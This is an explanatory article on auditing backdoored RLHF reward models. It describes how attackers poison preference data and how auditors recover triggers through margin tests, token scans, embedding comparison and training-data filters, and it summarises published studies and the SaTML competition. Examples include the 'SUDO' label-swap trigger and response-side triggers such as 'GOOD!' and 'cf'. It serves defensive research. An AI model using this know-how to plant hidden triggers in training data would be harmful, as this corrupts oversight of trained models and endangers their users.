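# Trigger inversion and reverse-engineering methods for auditing backdoored reward models

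## Backdoored reward models and what an auditor has to find

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make language models helpful and harmless, because human raters could not read every output. A backdoored reward model scores text normally unless the input contains a hidden trigger, often a particular word or string, which reverses or inflates the scores. An auditor usually does not know the trigger, or even whether there is one, so most of the work is searching for it.

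### How a reward model learns a ranking

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt $p$ and two responses, of which an annotator has labelled one chosen ($x_c$) and the other rejected ($x_r$). Nobody gives the responses absolute grades, so the model has to learn a score from comparisons alone. The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

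$$P(x_c \text{ preferred to } x_r \mid p) = \sigma\big(r(p, x_c) - r(p, x_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, averaged over all pairs. At a margin of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred under the formula, and the loss is 0.69. At +2 the loss drops to 0.13, and at −2, where the model has the order wrong, it is 2.13. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and the push is strongest for the pairs with the most negative margins.

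This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so an auditor can learn very little from a single score of 3.1 but a good deal from the margin between two scores. The loss also contains no check on the labels. If someone swaps the chosen and rejected responses, training teaches the opposite ranking just as readily.

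Developers use the trained reward model to improve the policy, the model that generates text. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No human ranks the responses at this stage, and training pushes the policy to produce whatever the reward model has wrongly learned to reward.

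### From flipped labels to a planted trigger

Preference data often come from anonymous annotators, and there is no answer key for checking their preferences. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only flip labels. The attacker chooses outcomes to promote or demote, then reverses a small number of existing comparisons. On safety data for LLaMA-7B, the attack had nearly 100% success at a poisoning rate (the share of training examples altered) of 0.3%.

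That attack has no trigger, so the damaged model misranks the target outcomes whenever they come up, and an auditor who tests those outcomes will see the fault. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, so ordinary testing will miss it unless the test set happens to contain the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, brought this idea to RLHF. Their attacker is an annotator who writes a harmful prompt, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" at the end, and then marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. With $t$ for the trigger, the attack on the reward model succeeds when two inequalities hold together:

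$$r(p, x_r) < r(p, x_c)$$

$$r(p + t, x_r) > r(p + t, x_c)$$

The margin is positive without the trigger, which keeps the backdoor hidden, and negative with it, which makes the backdoor useful to the attacker. The attack is also universal, meaning the attacker wants the trigger to reverse rankings on any prompt, not just prompts about one subject. This helps the auditor, because adding such a trigger to almost any batch of clean pairs should reveal its effect.

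Collecting new human feedback would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Anthropic's public RLHF dataset. They drew conversations at random from the part that annotators had rated for harmlessness, appended "SUDO" to the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models from LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.5% (212 examples) to 10% (4,253 examples). They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs twice, once as written and once with the trigger in every prompt. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the response humans chose gets the higher score.

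| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, clean prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The top row is the control. "SUDO" has no effect on an unpoisoned model, so the poisoning, not the word itself, causes the drop in accuracy in the later rows. With 212 altered examples, accuracy under the trigger falls to the low or middle forties. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 75% to 44%, which is about the mean of the two model sizes.) At 5% poisoning it is below 30% for both sizes, and doubling the rate to 10% lowers it by at most one more point. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changes, and the poisoned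 7B models score slightly above the unpoisoned one, so a standard benchmark would not reveal the backdoor.

The floor near 27% is roughly what one would expect, since a model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly and then reverses every ranking gets 27% right. At 0.5% poisoning the reversal is clearly partial, but accuracy alone doesn't show how partial, because the trigger may also correct some pairs that the model had ranked wrongly. A more useful measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly ranked pairs whose order reverses when a string is added. For the 7B model at 0.5%, the published accuracies are compatible with a flip rate anywhere between 43% and 77% (arithmetic from the table). Rando and Tramèr also plotted clean margins against triggered ones, which shows the reversal better than accuracy does.

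The attacker's choice of which examples to alter made little difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those on one topic such as murder, was weaker than random poisoning. By 4%, all three strategies left the 7B model between 28% and 31%. Six other trigger strings, including one that was a single token, followed similar trends.

Getting the backdoor into the policy was harder. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models and had them answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model then scored the answers, with the trigger removed from the prompt so that it could not affect the score. Under the standard setup, both policy sizes gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only once the poisoning rate reached about 5%. A rate of 3% was enough with a second pass of PPO or with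 the poison limited to a single topic, although the single-topic backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts for PPO, triggers included, and that nobody checks the labels. They regard 5% as probably impractical for a real attacker.

The gap between 0.5% and 5% matters to an auditor because a reward model can have a working backdoor even when the policy trained on it behaves well. A well-behaved policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is clean. Another developer could train a policy on the same reward model for longer and get a different result. This is a good reason to audit the reward model itself as well as the policy.

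Later attacks on preference data have moved away from fixed words. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used angry wording as the trigger and violent requests as the target. They generated more than 5,000 angry passages with GPT-4.1, grouped them by their position in a language model's embedding space, and attached the most central passage of each group to violent prompts with the preferences flipped. They wanted the backdoor to respond to angry phrasing absent from the poisoned data as well, and it generalised to unseen triggers better than the fixed-trigger attacks they compared it with. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so this is evidence about policies. Reward models train on pairs of the same form, so it seems likely, though this is an inference, that one could learn the same pattern and leave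 an auditor with no single string to recover.

### Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the response

The trigger "SUDO" is in the prompt, which both responses in a pair share. If it added five points to every score, the additions would cancel in the margin and the ranking would not change. A prompt-side trigger therefore has to change how the model compares responses, so that it penalises what it normally rewards.

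A response-side trigger can reverse a preference more easily because it sits inside one answer and only needs to raise that answer's score. If the clean margin is $m$ and the trigger adds a bonus $b$ to the rejected response's score, the order reverses when $b > m$, even if the rest of the model's judgement is unchanged.

The right test depends on whether the trigger works in the prompt or in the response. Appending candidate strings to prompts will find a trigger like "SUDO" but may miss one that works only inside a response. Adding the candidate to both responses in a preference pair may also miss it, because both rewards rise by a similar amount. The auditor has to add the string to only one response, preferably the rejected one, and check whether that response now scores higher than the other.

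Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of attack on actual reward models in an appendix to *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They put either the word "GOOD!" or the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" in front of responses in 1% of the training data and labelled those responses as preferred. They tested two models, a small GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, on four datasets (question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase). Attack success was the share of test cases in which the model wrongly preferred the response with the trigger. For LLaMA-7B, it averaged 85.5% with the word and 88.4% with the sentence, while average accuracy on clean data fell from 75.3% to 74.6% and 75.2% respectively. The small GPT-2 was about as vulnerable.

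These rates are high for so little poison, but the rate without poison would not be zero. A reward model with 75% accuracy scores the wrong response higher in about a quarter of pairs. "GOOD!" is also a word of praise, so an unpoisoned reward model might well score responses containing it somewhat higher. Shen and colleagues report no success rate for unpoisoned models with the same strings added, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the poison. Rando and Tramèr's control row provides this baseline for the prompt-side attack. Shen and colleagues also doubted that the attack is practical, arguing that most institutions select and guard their training data carefully.

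The largest body of results on score inflation comes from *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which attacked language models that act as judges, a kind of model related to reward models. These judges read an instruction, a response and a rubric, then write feedback and a verdict. The main judge was a Mistral 7B model that marks responses from 1 to 5. The attacker also controls the model under evaluation and trains it to put the trigger into everything it writes. With the rare token "cf" as the trigger and 10% of the judge's training data poisoned, the average mark on 80 benchmark prompts rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and the share of top marks rose from zero to 93.8%. GPT-4o-mini, used as an outside check, gave the triggered responses about 1.6. At 1% poisoning, the average still rose from 1.4 to 4.6.

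Those figures are for an attacker who can choose the inputs, the labels and which examples to alter, as someone publishing a finished model could. Tong and colleagues also tested two attackers with less control. A malicious annotator, who controls inputs and labels but not the selection of examples, raised the average mark to 2.96. Someone who only plants text on websites and hopes that a developer collects it, without controlling the labels, reached 2.33. The trigger can also be placed outside the response. Under full control, the average was 4.44 with the trigger in the rubric and 3.81 with it in the instruction, so an auditor of a judge has at least three places to look.

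It is less clear how closely the poisoned judge resembles a clean one when the trigger is absent. Tong and colleagues measured normal behaviour by exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores, which was only 42.5% before the attack and 45.0% after it. With agreement that low to begin with, the judge's behaviour could change a fair amount without the measure showing it.

Trigger inversion means reconstructing an unknown trigger by searching for an input that produces the backdoor behaviour. In BadJudge, Tong and colleagues argue that it does not apply to generative judges, which write their verdicts as text, because the space of possible outputs is too large to search. A reward model returns one number, so the auditor knows which quantity to change and in which direction, and with access to the weights can compute how each input token affects it. This suggests that inversion should be easier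 on a reward model than on a generative judge, but BadJudge does not test this.

### What the auditor holds

To find a prompt-side trigger, an auditor takes a set of clean preference pairs with positive margins and searches for a string $t$ that makes the margins negative on most of them. Checking a given string takes little compute, but finding the right one takes far more because LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens yields about 33 trillion three-token combinations. How the auditor can search these combinations depends mostly on what access they have.

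| The auditor has | What this allows | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for any text | Checking a candidate string | Margin testing; confirming the result of any other method |
| Clean preference pairs | Knowing which ranking is correct, so that a reversal is visible | Margin testing; token-by-token search |
| The model's weights | Reading embeddings and activations, computing gradients | Embedding comparison; gradient-guided search; activation analysis |
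| A clean reference model | Separating what poisoning changed from what is normal | Embedding comparison; ruling out strings that disturb any reward model |
| The training data | Looking for repeated strings and for examples that behave alike | Clustering the activations of training examples |

Few auditors will have all five. Someone who downloads a reward model from a public repository has the weights but probably not the training data, which may be impossible to get if the publisher is the attacker. An outside tester with access to an interface has scores and their own preference pairs, so they can check guesses but have little to guide them towards a good one. A developer auditing its own model has the weights and data but may lack a clean reference model, since every model trained on the same preference data will share the same poison.

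The clean reference model is the hardest of these to obtain. It should be fine-tuned from the same base model as the suspect and use the same tokenizer, so that the auditor can compare the two token by token. The base model itself sometimes serves as a substitute. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) describes backdoor detection on five poisoned LLaMA-2 7B policies, each with a different trigger, using the original Llama2-7b as the reference. The method treats the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to a response as an implicit reward. When the suspect is a reward model instead of a policy, a plain base model could serve as a reference for embeddings and activations but not for scores, because it has no scoring layer.

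Some newer methods start from a pool of ordinary prompts rather than strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks 518 groups of prompts, written without knowledge of the triggers, by how closely each seems to relate to a suspect model's hidden behaviour. The method needs access to the model's weights and gives the auditor a topic or type of input to investigate. This might work better than a token search for a trigger such as angry wording.

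Few direct tests have been run on reward models. In one, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the internal activations of the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released with 10% poisoning to try to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. The experimenters already knew the trigger and trained their detector on examples containing it, so they tested recognition of a known trigger, which is easier than the auditor's task.

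Most of the evidence on finding an unknown trigger comes from chat models and text classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (2026), for example, tests trigger inversion on text classifiers with the one-token trigger "mb" and the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". A classifier backdoor sends inputs to a fixed wrong label. A prompt-side backdoor in a reward model has no fixed label to target, because it acts on the order of two responses and the correct order differs from pair to pair. An auditor can treat which response scores higher as a two-way classification and reuse many of the same methods, but whether their success rates carry over to reward models is untested.

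## Testing for abnormal reward margins

An auditor who suspects a particular string can test it with nothing more than access to scores and some clean preference pairs held out from training. The reward model scores each pair as written and again with the string $t$ in the prompt, which gives a clean margin $m_i$ and a triggered margin $m_i(t)$ for pair $i$. With $n$ pairs, the mean margin change and its paired test statistic are

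$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_i(t) - m_i\big), \qquad T = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the individual changes. $T$ is the mean change in units of its standard error, the typical amount by which the mean would vary from one sample of pairs to another. Margins differ a great deal between pairs, because some rejected responses are much worse than others, and comparing each pair with itself removes that variation.

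The flip rate is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of the changes. It also covers only pairs that start out correctly ranked, so the rankings can only get worse, and any string that disturbs the scores a little will push some narrow margins below zero. The auditor therefore needs a baseline, and the simplest is the flip rate for random strings of the same length inserted at the same place.

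### Flip rates with a known trigger

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* measures the flip rate for a real trigger, "SUDO", on the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released with 10% poisoning. Putting the trigger just before the assistant's final turn reversed 92.5% of the correctly ranked pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 96.9% of those built from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The attacker had poisoned only harmlessness data, so for this model at least, the auditor's test pairs don't have to resemble the poisoned ones.

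The same model's 27.2% accuracy under the trigger understates how completely the trigger reverses its rankings. If the trigger flips 92.5% of the pairs the model ranked correctly, the remaining 7.5% contribute only about 5.5 points to that accuracy. The other 22 points or so must come from pairs that the model ranked incorrectly without the trigger and correctly with it. This calculation combines figures from two papers, which used test sets of nearly the same size from the same data.

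A high flip rate does not by itself show that someone planted a trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tried to reverse rankings without one. On the poisoned model, meaning-preserving paraphrases of the responses flipped 30.7% of the harmlessness pairs. Adding stock phrases that warned readers against the chosen response and praised the rejected one flipped 26.6%. On Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model with no known backdoor, the phrases flipped 76.0% of the harmlessness pairs and 99.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs. These are strong baselines, because the experimenters used gradients to choose which words to paraphrase and tried up to five combinations of phrases on each pair. Still, the results show that text added to responses can overturn most of a reward model's rankings without any poisoning.

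They also show that one reversed pair is almost no evidence that an unknown candidate is the trigger. The paper's procedure for applying a trigger treats one reversal as confirmation of the backdoor, which is reasonable when the experimenter already knows the trigger.

### The clean-against-triggered margin plot

Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair's clean margin on the horizontal axis and its triggered margin on the vertical axis. For reward models trained on clean data, the two margins have a strong positive correlation, as one would expect if "SUDO" has no effect. As the poisoning rate rises, the pairs with the largest clean margins start to get a higher score for the harmful response when the trigger is present, and the correlation turns negative. They normalised both axes, so the plots show the direction of the relationship but not the absolute size of the margins.

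The poisoned examples probably teach the model to use the same evidence with the opposite sign when the trigger is present. An obviously harmful response loses many points without the trigger and gains many with it, while a nearly tied pair of responses stays nearly tied.

A fall in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish this from other kinds of damage. The table below gives invented margins for four pairs, three of which the model ranks correctly, under four strings with different effects.

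| | Clean margin | No effect | Flattens the margins | Reverses the rankings | Subtracts 2 from each margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 1.0 |
| Pair B | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Pair C | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Pair D | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.8 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Flip rate | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
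| Mean change | | 0.00 | −1.05 | −1.85 | −2.00 |
| Correlation with clean margin | | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

The flattening string might be a line of gibberish that makes the prompt hard to read, which lowers accuracy to chance without teaching the model a new preference. This matters most at low poisoning rates. At 0.5%, the 7B model's accuracy under the trigger is 42.5%, only 7.5 points below chance, and a flattening string would produce a similar result. The correlation distinguishes the backdoor trigger from a flattening string.

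The last two columns have the same accuracy but opposite correlations. When a response-side trigger raises a response's score by two points, adding it to the rejected response subtracts a constant two points from every margin. The correlation stays positive, and the narrowest margins flip first. A negative correlation therefore indicates a prompt-side trigger that reverses rankings, and an auditor who looked only for negative correlations would miss the kind of backdoor that Shen and colleagues planted.

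The best test pairs therefore depend on where the trigger appears. For a prompt-side trigger, pairs with wide clean margins are the most informative, because a string that only adds noise will seldom reverse their ranking. For a response-side trigger, pairs with narrow margins are more sensitive, but many ordinary words will also reverse their ranking.

### Scanning every token

An auditor with no candidate trigger can test every token in the vocabulary. This would find a one-token trigger such as "$", one of the alternatives that Rando and Tramèr tested. But the scan runs thousands of tests, so some harmless strings will look suspicious by chance.

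The following example is illustrative, with figures close to those for 0.5% poisoning. Suppose the reward model is 73% accurate on clean pairs and the trigger lowers this to 44%. The standard error of an accuracy of 73% on $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{n}}$$

which is 2.0 percentage points for 500 pairs and 6.3 for 50. The fall of 29 points is therefore about 14.6 standard errors on 500 pairs and 4.6 on 50. For a single string chosen in advance, either result would be overwhelming.

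Suppose the auditor tests all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary. If the results for harmless tokens follow a normal curve, the most extreme will typically reach about 4.1 standard errors by chance. The trigger's expected result of 4.6 is barely above that, and with 50 pairs its actual result will fall below 4.1 roughly one time in three.

The normal approximation also understates the test's false alarm rate at this sample size. Under the exact binomial distribution, a harmless token has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of bringing accuracy down to 44% or lower on 50 pairs. With 32,000 tokens per scan, the test would produce about one false alarm as strong as the real trigger every two scans.

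The calculation treats each token's accuracy as if it came from a fresh sample, but the auditor tests every token on the same pairs. This reduces the standard error, because a harmless token leaves most pairs in their original order. If it changes the order of 10% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the standard error of the change in accuracy on 50 pairs is 4.5 points, and the trigger's fall is 6.5 standard errors. The 10% is a guess, and the auditor would have to measure the real figure with random tokens.

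The other constraint is compute. Each pair has two responses to score, so testing 32,000 tokens on 50 pairs takes 3.2 million scorings, and testing them on 500 pairs would take 32 million. Most of that extra scoring would be spent on tokens that 50 pairs are enough to rule out, so the auditor could scan in two stages. The first stage tests every token on 50 pairs and keeps those that bring accuracy below about 57%, or 2.5 standard errors under the clean value. It will keep about 200 harmless tokens by chance, and it will keep the trigger about 97% of the time. The second stage tests the remaining tokens on 500 new pairs, because those tokens were selected for low accuracy on the old ones.

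| Design | Scorings | Typical chance maximum at the final test | Trigger's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs for every token | 3.2 million | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 500 pairs for every token | 32 million | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| 50 pairs for every token, then 500 new pairs for about 200 survivors | 3.4 million | 2.7 | 14.6 |

The two-stage scan requires about 6% more scorings than the 50-pair scan and leaves a wide gap between the trigger and the harmless token that scores highest by chance. Shrinking the first stage to 20 pairs would raise the total to about 8 million scorings, because more than 6,000 tokens would have to pass to the second stage to keep the same 97% chance of retaining the trigger.

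Scans of this kind are feasible. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open-source reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. To study the models' values, not to find backdoors, they used each token as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. An auditor's first stage on LLaMA-2 would take 12.5 times as many scorings as one of the Gemma scans, and each scoring would take longer because the conversations are longer. With a Gemma vocabulary, the chance maximum would rise only to about 4.6, but the first stage would take 25.6 million scorings.

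LLaMA-2's vocabulary gives about a billion two-token strings, and testing them all on 50 pairs would take about 100 billion scorings. An exhaustive scan is therefore practical mainly for one-token triggers, unless the auditor can first cut down the vocabulary.

No published study appears to have run a margin scan on a backdoored reward model without knowing the trigger. The experimenters who measured the 92.5% flip rate already knew the trigger, and *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* applies its related score to policies rather than reward models. The costs and error rates above are calculated rather than measured.

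### Tokens with real effects

Testing more pairs will rule out chance results, but not ordinary words that really do change a model's scores. For example, *CSO-LLM* trained a small Flan-T5 classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned 0.5% of the data so that "Tell me seriously." would make it label a negative review positive. The trigger worked every time. About 30,000 single tokens were then ranked by how far each one shifted the classifier's average margin towards "positive". Words such as "Effective", "adept" and "Handy" ranked highest, while "seriously", the most telling word of the trigger, came 830th.

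The same scan of a clean classifier put "loves" and "masterpiece" near the top. On the clean model, "awful" shifted the margin towards "negative" more than any single token shifted the poisoned model's margin towards "positive", the backdoor's target label. A threshold low enough to catch the backdoor would therefore also have flagged the clean model. *CSO-LLM* addresses this by penalising tokens that move the model's activations towards those of a normal positive review. With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd and "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th.

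How much this problem affects reward models probably depends on where the auditor puts the token. Much of the effect of a word like "awful" should cancel in the margin if the word is in the prompt, but not if it is in only one response. On one Gemma-based reward model, Christian and colleagues found scores above 4 for one-word answers such as "LOVE" and "wonder" and below −9 for "murderers". A scan that puts tokens in one response would therefore probably rank words of praise highest whether or not the model had a backdoor. This is an inference from clean reward models and a poisoned classifier, since neither study scanned a poisoned reward model.

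An auditor can account for both chance and ordinary words by setting the threshold from clean models instead of a formula. The auditor runs the same scan on one or more clean reward models and flags the suspect only if its largest result exceeds all of theirs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests this rule on language models, using a statistic computed from the weights instead of margins. The rule flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the rule still flagged every backdoored model in that run. For one model family, however, the threshold depended on a single clean model. An auditor of reward models could also set the wrong threshold this way,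 because a clean model trained differently from the suspect may have a different range of normal results.

### Flagging suspicious training pairs

An auditor who has the training data and a trusted reward model can also use margins to find pairs whose responses an attacker has swapped. The trusted model scores both responses in each pair, and the auditor subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. If the responses were swapped, this margin will usually be negative, and strongly negative when the trusted model is confident. The trigger should not affect the scores, because the trusted model never trained on it. Removing the pairs with the lowest margins is equivalent to removing those with the highest Bradley-Terry loss under the trusted model, because the loss rises as the margin falls.

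Reward models often disagree with honest labels. Suppose the trusted model is 73% accurate and the attacker has poisoned 212 of about 42,500 pairs, as in Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% condition. The model will contradict about 155 of the poisoned labels and roughly 11,400 honest ones, so only 1.3% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. At 5% poisoning, the share is still only about one in eight. Flagging only confident disagreements should raise this share, but would miss the poisoned pairs in which the two responses are similar.

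Grouping the disagreements by string looks more promising. All 212 poisoned prompts contain the trigger, and on those prompts the trusted model would contradict the label about 73% of the time, compared with 27% across the whole dataset. On 212 pairs, that difference is about 15 standard errors, far above the largest difference expected by chance, even among a very large number of strings. So the filter could be quite good at identifying the trigger, even though it is nearly useless for deciding which pairs to delete. This is again a calculation, and it assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the trusted model is clean.

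Published tests of data filters are mostly discouraging, although none used exactly this filter. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, poisoned 5% of the same harmlessness data and trained policies on it by direct preference optimization (DPO). Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison under all three methods of choosing which pairs to poison. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had picked the pairs that a clean policy ranked most confidently, but it failed when the pairs were chosen at random or by their gradients.

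The model in this test had trained on the poisoned data, so it had probably learned to agree with the poisoned labels, which would explain the low loss on poisoned pairs. A trusted model would rank the same pairs the other way and give them a very high loss. If this explanation is right, the result is a good reason not to filter data with the suspect model, but it is little evidence about filtering with a clean one.

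Wu and colleagues tested several existing defences against data poisoning on reward models, using an attack that flips labels without adding a trigger. No defence was consistently effective, and on the safety data for LLaMA-7B, the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

*Insider Training*, a preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, gives the fullest account of false positives. They poisoned instruction data to make a chat model express fondness for either turkeys or the United Kingdom, and tested filters based on word frequency, meaning and another language model's judgement. None of the filters uses margins, and the data were not preference pairs. In the experiments where a grading model trained the chat model, the meaning-based filter caught 68% of the turkey examples and flagged 1% of the clean ones. No filter caught more than 11% of the hand-written examples about the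 United Kingdom.

Draganov and colleagues then ran two of the filters on a clean dataset of harmful prompts, like those developers use to teach models to refuse. The word-frequency filter, which they had set to flag 10% of clean examples based on ordinary instruction data, flagged 77.6% of this dataset. The meaning-based filter, with the same target, flagged 13.6%. Harmlessness data for reward models contains many such prompts, so an auditor should set the threshold for any filter, including one based on margins, using clean preference pairs from a similar source.

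## Narrowing the candidate tokens by comparing embeddings

Cutting LLaMA-2's vocabulary to a pool of 60 tokens would reduce the number of scorings needed to test every two-token string on 50 pairs from about 100 billion to 360,000. An auditor can narrow the vocabulary to such a pool by comparing the suspect model's embeddings, the vectors it stores for its tokens, with those of a closely related model and picking out the tokens whose vectors differ unusually. The auditor needs the weights of both models but doesn't have to run either one.

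### Why a repeated trigger moves its embeddings

A language model starts by looking up each input token in its embedding table. In LLaMA-2 7B, every token has a row of 4,096 numbers. If $e_t$ is the row for token $t$ and $h_j$ is the vector the model looks up at position $j$, the gradient of the training loss $L$ for that row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{j\,:\,\text{token}_j = t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}$$

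The sum covers only the positions where the token appears, so the training data don't change the embedding of a token that is absent from them. Some models also use the embedding table to predict the next token, so every row moves a little at each step, but LLaMA-2 has a separate output layer. A rare fragment might appear a few times in 42,000 conversations, but more than 10,000 times if an attacker puts it in a quarter of the prompts.

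The direction of the training updates probably matters as well. An ordinary word appears in many unrelated sentences, so the updates to its embedding partly cancel. A trigger always comes with an altered label, so the updates to its embedding should mostly point in the same direction, at least until the model has learned the backdoor and the loss on those examples becomes small.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used the frequency effect on BERT text classifiers. They compared each backdoored classifier with the public BERT model it started from, and argued that an ordinary word's embedding moves roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in normal text, $f_t$. A trigger breaks this pattern because it is far more common in the poisoned data than in normal text. Their score for a token is

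$$\frac{\lVert e_t^{\text{suspect}} - e_t^{\text{base}} \rVert_2}{\log \max(f_t, 20)}$$

The numerator is the L2 (straight-line) distance between the two vectors. The floor of 20 keeps very rare words from scoring highly just because the denominator is tiny. On a film-review classifier, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1.

Frequency doesn't seem to fully explain how far a token's embedding moves during training. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, inserted triggers into 10% of a classifier's training data, once with the attacker's labels and once with the original labels. In the backdoored model, the trigger's embeddings moved significantly more than those of clean tokens that appeared equally often. The number of trigger tokens made almost no difference to the size of the shift.

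The same experiments suggest that the signal may be weak in practice. When Jiang and colleagues trained only BERT's embedding table, a trigger word's embedding moved almost 0.1 further than those of clean tokens. When they trained all the parameters, the difference was only about 0.01, presumably because most of the learning then happened in the other layers. An auditor who has the training data can recover the stronger signal by retraining only the embedding table on that data. Jiang and colleagues use this approach to look for suspicious tokens.

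### The 2024 SaTML competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the main test on larger models, a competition at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The organisers fine-tuned five LLaMA-2 7B policies on Anthropic's harmlessness data, using the attack from Rando and Tramèr's earlier paper. Each policy had a different trigger and a poisoning rate of 25%, five times the rate the earlier paper found to be enough.

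For each policy, entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the policy answer harmfully when added to the end of any prompt. The string could not contain instructions or make the policy repeat one fixed answer. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

All the backdoors were in policies. The organisers also supplied a reward model for measuring how harmful the policies' answers were, but they had trained it on the same data without any poison. The competition therefore provides evidence about finding triggers in policies, but doesn't show how well the same methods work on a backdoored reward model.

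If $t_j$ is the string submitted for policy $j$, and $\pi_j(p + t_j)$ is that policy's answer to prompt $p$ with the string attached, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} r\big(p,\ \pi_j(p + t_j)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the clean reward model and $D$ is a private set of 2,300 prompts. Safe answers get high rewards, so the entrant with the lowest total wins. The competition received 12 valid entries.

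| Strings | Total score |
|---|---|
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |
| TML (first place) | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 12.0 |

Random strings also made these policies less safe, lowering the total on the validation prompts from about 12.6 to 4.2. That is roughly a sixth of the drop that the planted triggers caused (calculated from the published averages). The top three entries lowered the total much further. But the score depends only on how harmful the answers are, so an entrant could do well with a string quite unlike the planted one. TML won without recovering any of the five triggers exactly, while Mitka recovered one in full.

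TML and Mitka both relied on comparing embeddings, while Cod used a genetic algorithm and finished nine points behind Mitka. This is encouraging for embedding comparison, but it wasn't the only reason for TML's lead. Rando and colleagues report that TML's string for one policy made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, and that TML found this string by using gradients, rather than embedding comparison, to choose the tokens. The teams also searched in different ways, so it's hard to say how much embedding comparison contributed.

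### TML's intersection of shortlists

Fine-tuning on harmlessness data shifts the embeddings of words that are common in the data away from their base-model values, whether or not there is a backdoor. The five policies shared a base model, a tokenizer and the underlying dataset, but had different triggers. The ordinary shifts should therefore be similar in all five, so subtracting one policy's embeddings from another's largely removes them and leaves the trigger's shift.

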